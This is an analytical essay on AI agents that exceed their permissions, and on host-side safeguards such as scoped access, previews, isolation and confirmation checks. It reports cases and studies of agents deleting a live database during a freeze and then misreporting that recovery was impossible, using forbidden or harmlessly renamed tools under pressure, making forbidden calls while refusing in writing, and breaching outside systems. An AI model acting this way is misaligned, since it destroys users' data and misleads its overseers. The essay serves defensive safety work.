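In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that writes and hosts software for its users. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent should change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then reported that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

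Lemkin published parts of the conversation, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. Replit responded by automatically separating the databases that agents use for development from the live ones. It also began work on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything.

The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, while the agent had permission to delete the database the whole time. A better model would presumably ignore such an instruction less often, but Replit's separation of the databases protects the live data even when the model gets it wrong. The false report about restoration matters too, because a user who believed it might have given up on data that was still there. (One case can't tell us how often agents do this.)

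### Doing more than the user asked

Overreach can be much less dramatic. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) asked DeepSeek V3.2 to check a single logging setting on a simulated system. After reading the setting, the model called the same tool again without naming a setting, in effect requesting the entire configuration. Nobody had tried to trick it, and the task did not require the second call.

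Tests of hacking ability have produced more alarming examples. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the number of tests, these counts don't give a rate or show that one model is more prone to overreach than the other.

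Overreach contributed to OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, The Wall Street Journal) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had and hadn't done, and at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

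OpenAI reports that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. So progress on this problem can reverse from one version to the next, even at the same company.

Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. The two are hard to separate because the habit of trying another way after a failed step makes an agent far more likely to finish a long chain of actions, but also leads it to treat a missing permission as an obstacle to get around.

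### When only the forbidden tool works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation. Each of its 979 scenarios gives an agent a job, a task and two tools that could complete the task. The instructions forbid one of the tools by name and describe the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, with an explanation that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, not in the agent's call.

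If the agent gives up or uses 12 turns without finishing, it gets a message that increases the pressure. For example, a more senior manager might announce an earlier deadline. A run can include up to 12 of these messages, and ends early if the agent calls the forbidden tool. The researchers ran every scenario under each of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, money, scarce computing resources, offers of more power, threats to replace the agent, and hints that nobody is checking. This produced 5,874 tasks, all concerning cyberattacks, biological or chemical hazards, or AI systems that copy themselves and gather resources.

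The table gives the share of scenarios in which some of the 12 models used the forbidden tool. In the last column, the tool has a harmless-sounding name.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
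| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The effect of a tool's name is the most worrying result for a marketplace, where publishers name their own tools. In one scenario the researchers renamed `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` to `enable_direct_log_access_mode`. The tool did the same thing, and the instructions still forbade it and explained why. Failure to recognize the rule wasn't the problem, because the models answered "no" over 99% of the time when the researchers asked whether they could use the forbidden tools.

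It is debatable how far these numbers apply to real work. Sehwag and colleagues acknowledge that the tools were simulated, and a model might be more careless or more careful than usual when a task looks like a test. The permitted tool never works, so the model can stay safe only by continuing to fail or by giving up, and if it gives up, it gets another message. Real managers do sometimes behave like this, but most real tasks have a legitimate solution.

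The comparison also has a statistical weakness. A run without pressure gives the agent one round in which to go wrong, while a full run gives it 13. GPT-4o used the forbidden tool in 4.7% of scenarios without pressure. If it had the same independent chance in each of 13 rounds, the total would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)^13 ≈ 47%

which is almost exactly the 46.1% observed. Repetition alone could therefore explain GPT-4o's result. It can't explain Gemini 2.0 Flash's, because 13 chances of 3.7% come to only 39%, about half of the observed rate. For that model, the pressure or the long series of errors must have made a difference.

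Either explanation is a reason for a host to stop an agent after a few failed attempts and hand the task to a person before the agent tries something forbidden.

### Refusing in words while making the call

A user may also ask for something harmful. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but they mostly test this training on written answers. Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether the training also affects tool calls by giving six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law. Each field had seven scenarios that invited a forbidden action, such as retrieving identifiable patient records. Five scenarios used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, and two contained a plain request. The researchers used fixed rules in code to determine whether a call was forbidden.

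The researchers also varied the model's standing instructions. One version was neutral, one told the model to check that each action was authorised, and one encouraged it to use tools freely. The table gives the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral | Cautious | Encouraging tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
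| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Some models made the forbidden call and then refused in their written answer. This happened in 219 runs, about 5%, even with the cautious instructions. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing 266 times but had made a forbidden call in 211 of those cases, so it would have seemed much safer than it was to anyone reading only its answers.

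Claude's lead overstates how well it follows the rules, because with neutral instructions it called no tools in 74% of runs and so couldn't make a forbidden call in them. In runs with at least one call, all six models stayed within the rules only 11 to 24% of the time. DeepSeek's improvement in the last column has the same cause, since for unclear reasons it used tools less when encouraged to use them more.

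Some of the contradictions are also less serious than they sound, because the researchers scored the final message, which comes after the calls. A model would count as contradicting itself if it fetched some records and then, after reading them, refused to pass them on, even though the user never received the data. This is a reasonable defence if the call only looked something up, but not if it deleted the records. The simulated tools also returned everything they held, whatever the query, while a real clinic's software might have blocked the request.

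Cartagena and Teixeira then added software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal details from the results. With neutral instructions, this reduced the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. In one run, Claude recognized a jailbreak and resolved in its reasoning not to cooperate. It then requested four secret passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that the system's access controls would determine whether the user was entitled to them. The controls blocked the requests, which would have gone through if the people who built the host had relied on the model to refuse.

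Two later studies help explain the gap between what models say and the tool calls they make. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and also found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of its tool calls. In four of the five models, the internal signal that accompanies a refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal prevented fewer than half of the unsafe calls in most of the models, so the weaker signal can't be the only cause.

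*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained small open models to refuse harmful requests in text. Three of them then made harmful tool calls less often, by 20 to 62 percentage points. After the same training, one other model produced repetitive nonsense and two stopped calling tools for harmless requests. Each model was trained only once, so this is weak evidence about which models will benefit. It does suggest that refusals learned in text can carry over to tool calls, and that a developer has to test the calls to find out whether they have.

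### Making a bad call less harmful

The first safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's judgement is to limit its access. DeepSeek couldn't have requested the whole configuration if the tool had required the name of a setting. Similarly, the dentist's server could let the receptionist's agent move only the appointments on Tuesday 8 December, with the permission expiring that evening. If the agent misread an instruction, it could then disrupt that day's appointments but not the whole month's.

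A preview helps with the actions that remain. The server works out what a request would change but doesn't change it yet. For the 20 appointments, it might return this:

```json
{
  "preview_id": "pv-77",
  "appointments_moved": 20,
  "appointments_cancelled": 0,
  "patients_texted": 20,
  "valid_until": "2026-12-07T17:10"
}
```

The receptionist sees these totals with the list of new times. If she approves, the agent sends back the `preview_id`, and the server makes exactly those changes, or refuses if somebody has since booked one of the slots. The server should write the summary because the model might describe its plan wrongly, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did with its actions. A publisher can still leave something out. If the preview doesn't count the text messages, the receptionist won't know that 20 patients are about to get one.

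Some mistakes will get past the preview, so it helps if the server can undo them. It can hide a deleted record for 30 days before erasing it. It can also keep each patient's old slot until the receptionist has checked the whole batch, though nobody else can book that slot in the meantime. The server can wait ten minutes before sending a text message, since nobody can recall it afterwards. Backups are a last resort. If the practice makes one at 2:00 each night and an agent deletes the diary at 17:00, restoring the backup loses the bookings made in those 15 hours. The agent must have no way to delete the backups.

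Isolation keeps an agent's mistakes away from anything valuable by having the agent work on a copy, as Replit now does with databases. It has to cover the network as well as the data. During testing in 2026, OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this only a week later. The company then paused new training for two weeks, added monitoring and isolated its test environments further. Isolation is less useful when a task is meant to change something outside the copy. If an agent moves an appointment in a copy of a diary, for example, someone eventually has to let the change through to the real one.

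### What 509 alarms do to the person who reads them

A host can ask a person to confirm risky calls. It might identify them using the read-only and destructive labels, or a separate check for harmful actions. But because harmful actions are rare, even a fairly good check will flag many harmless calls for each harmful one, and reviewing them becomes tiresome.

Suppose agents at a large company take 10,000 actions in a day, of which 10 are harmful. A check catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

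- real alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500
- total: about 509

Only 1.8% of the alarms are real, and one harmful action goes through without an alarm.

At 30 seconds each, 509 alarms take more than four hours to read. The reviewer sees about 55 false alarms for every real one, so approving without looking is right 98% of the time, and most people would soon start doing that. If the reviewer properly reads only half of the alarms, the company stops four or five harmful actions instead of nine, even though the check flags the same actions. Blocking flagged actions automatically would spare the reviewer this work but would also stop about 500 legitimate actions a day.

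A false-alarm rate of 5% isn't unusually high. Cartagena and Teixeira's rules were written for specific tools, yet legitimate requests still triggered them in 3.8% of runs. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse or unauthorised behaviour. They could then slow, pause or stop the task, and users might have to review the flagged work.

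The company could improve the check in several ways:

| Change | Alarms | Real alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 9 | 1.8% |
| Catch 99% of harmful actions instead of 90% | 509 | 10 | 1.9% |
| Wrongly flag 0.5% instead of 5% | 59 | 9 | 15% |
| Check only the 1,000 riskiest actions | 59 | 9 | 15% |

Reducing false alarms changes the reviewer's workload much more than catching more of the harmful actions does. The last row gets the same result without a better check, because only the 1,000 riskiest actions are checked. This assumes that all 10 harmful actions are among them, which is plausible only if the other 9,000 can do little damage. Restricting access and making actions reversible limit that damage, so these safeguards also make confirmation work better.

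### Harmless calls that add up

A more basic limitation of checking calls one at a time is that permitted calls can cause harm in combination. Suppose one of the practice's tools lists each day's treatments by time, without names, so that staff can prepare the instruments. Another lists patients' names by time, for the front desk. Each list is harmless enough for the people who use it. But if the receptionist asks the agent for a complete schedule on the shared calendar, the agent may match the two lists by time and show everyone in the building who is having which treatment. A check on single calls would allow this, because both look-ups and writing to the calendar are permitted.

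Cartagena and Teixeira cite a study of deliberate attacks in which harmless-looking calls combined into harmful sequences more than 90% of the time. An agent would presumably do this far less often by accident. But the study shows that rules that check each call separately aren't enough, and Cartagena and Teixeira's own blocking software has the same weakness.

Nobody can write a rule for every combination of calls, because a chain of 20 contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. It's more practical to cap running totals, such as total spending, or to attach conditions that stay with data through later calls. A list of treatments, for example, could carry a tag that prevents anyone from combining it with names, much as CaMeL's tags control who may read a value.

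The host can also judge a whole task at once. If the company's 10,000 actions belong to 500 tasks of 20 calls each, and the 10 harmful actions fall in different tasks, a check with the same accuracy would raise about 34 alarms, 9 of them real. Each alarm would take longer to review, and the accuracy might be lower because a whole task is harder to judge than one call. The bigger drawback is that the harm may already be done by the time the task is finished and can be checked. The host can avoid this by checking a preview of the whole task when the agent knows its steps in advance.

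### Are narrow tools safer than a browser?

Most of these safeguards are easier to apply to a narrow tool such as `move_appointment` than to a browser agent's mouse clicks. With `move_appointment`, the host can ask for a preview, limit the number of moves and keep a record that a person can understand. By this argument, an open marketplace could make agents safer by giving them narrow tools for jobs they now do with a browser.

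Some evidence suggests that browsers are risky. Cartagena and Teixeira mention an earlier study in which a browser agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people reworded the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat. But that study didn't compare the browser with narrow tools, and models with narrow tools also made many forbidden calls in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests.

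The opposing argument is that every new action tool is another way to do harm. A larger catalogue contains more combinations of tools that nobody has considered. Publishers can also give dangerous tools harmless names, and in PropensityBench such names made models much more willing to use the tools. A host built around a marketplace will probably encourage its model to use tools, and similar encouragement increased forbidden calls in five of the six models Cartagena and Teixeira tested.

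Both arguments can be right, because one concerns the risk of each task and the other the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a browser agent does something harmful in 5 of every 1,000 tasks, while an agent with a suitable narrow tool does so in 1 of every 1,000. If narrow tools cover 60% of the tasks and the browser handles the rest, the expected number of harmful tasks is

600 × 0.001 + 400 × 0.005 = 2.6

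per 1,000, or about half as many as before. But narrow tools also make agents cheaper to run, so people will give them more to do. Once they do nearly twice as many tasks, the total harm is back where it started. It could still be worth it, since people also get twice as much work done.

The calculation assumes that the agent uses the narrow tool where one exists, and doesn't switch to the browser whenever that tool rejects a request. General-purpose tools still account for half of the downloads in Stein's study, so developers don't seem to be giving them up. A marketplace is therefore most likely to improve safety in jobs like appointment booking, where a few tools cover everything and the host can remove the browser. Where the browser has to stay, more action tools mostly add risk, unless the host also restricts which sites the agent can visit and what it can do there.

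### Many agents, one mistake

A mistake that is tolerable in one agent can be much worse when thousands of agents use the same model. Suppose 1,000 dental practices each have an agent with a 1% chance of ruining the appointment diary each day. If the failures are independent, about 10 diaries are ruined a day, and the software supplier can help those practices restore their bookings. If all the agents run on one model and misread a new tool description in the same way, all 1,000 diaries might be ruined on one day in a hundred and none on the other 99. The average is still 10 a day, but the supplier couldn't help 1,000 practices at once.

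A shared model also weakens the checks. If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions, only 1% get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses the same actions, the full 10% could get past both. A model from another company should help, though perhaps less than we'd hope. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests with neutral instructions, all six models made the fewest forbidden calls in the same two fields, employment and law. In PropensityBench, nearly every model was prone to the same few kinds of dangerous action. Developers train on much of the same text with similar methods, so it isn't surprising that their models share some weaknesses.

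The supplier can protect its customers by introducing changes gradually. If it gives a new tool description to 10 practices first and waits a day, a shared misreading ruins 10 diaries instead of 1,000. The company that makes the model can do the same with a new version. The supplier is also the only one who can see all the practices at once. On a single host, one agent moving one practice's appointments looks normal, but the supplier can detect 1,000 agents doing it in the same minute and block further changes until someone has checked them. That limit would sometimes block legitimate work, for instance when a snowstorm closes every practice in a region and their agents all need to move Tuesday's appointments.
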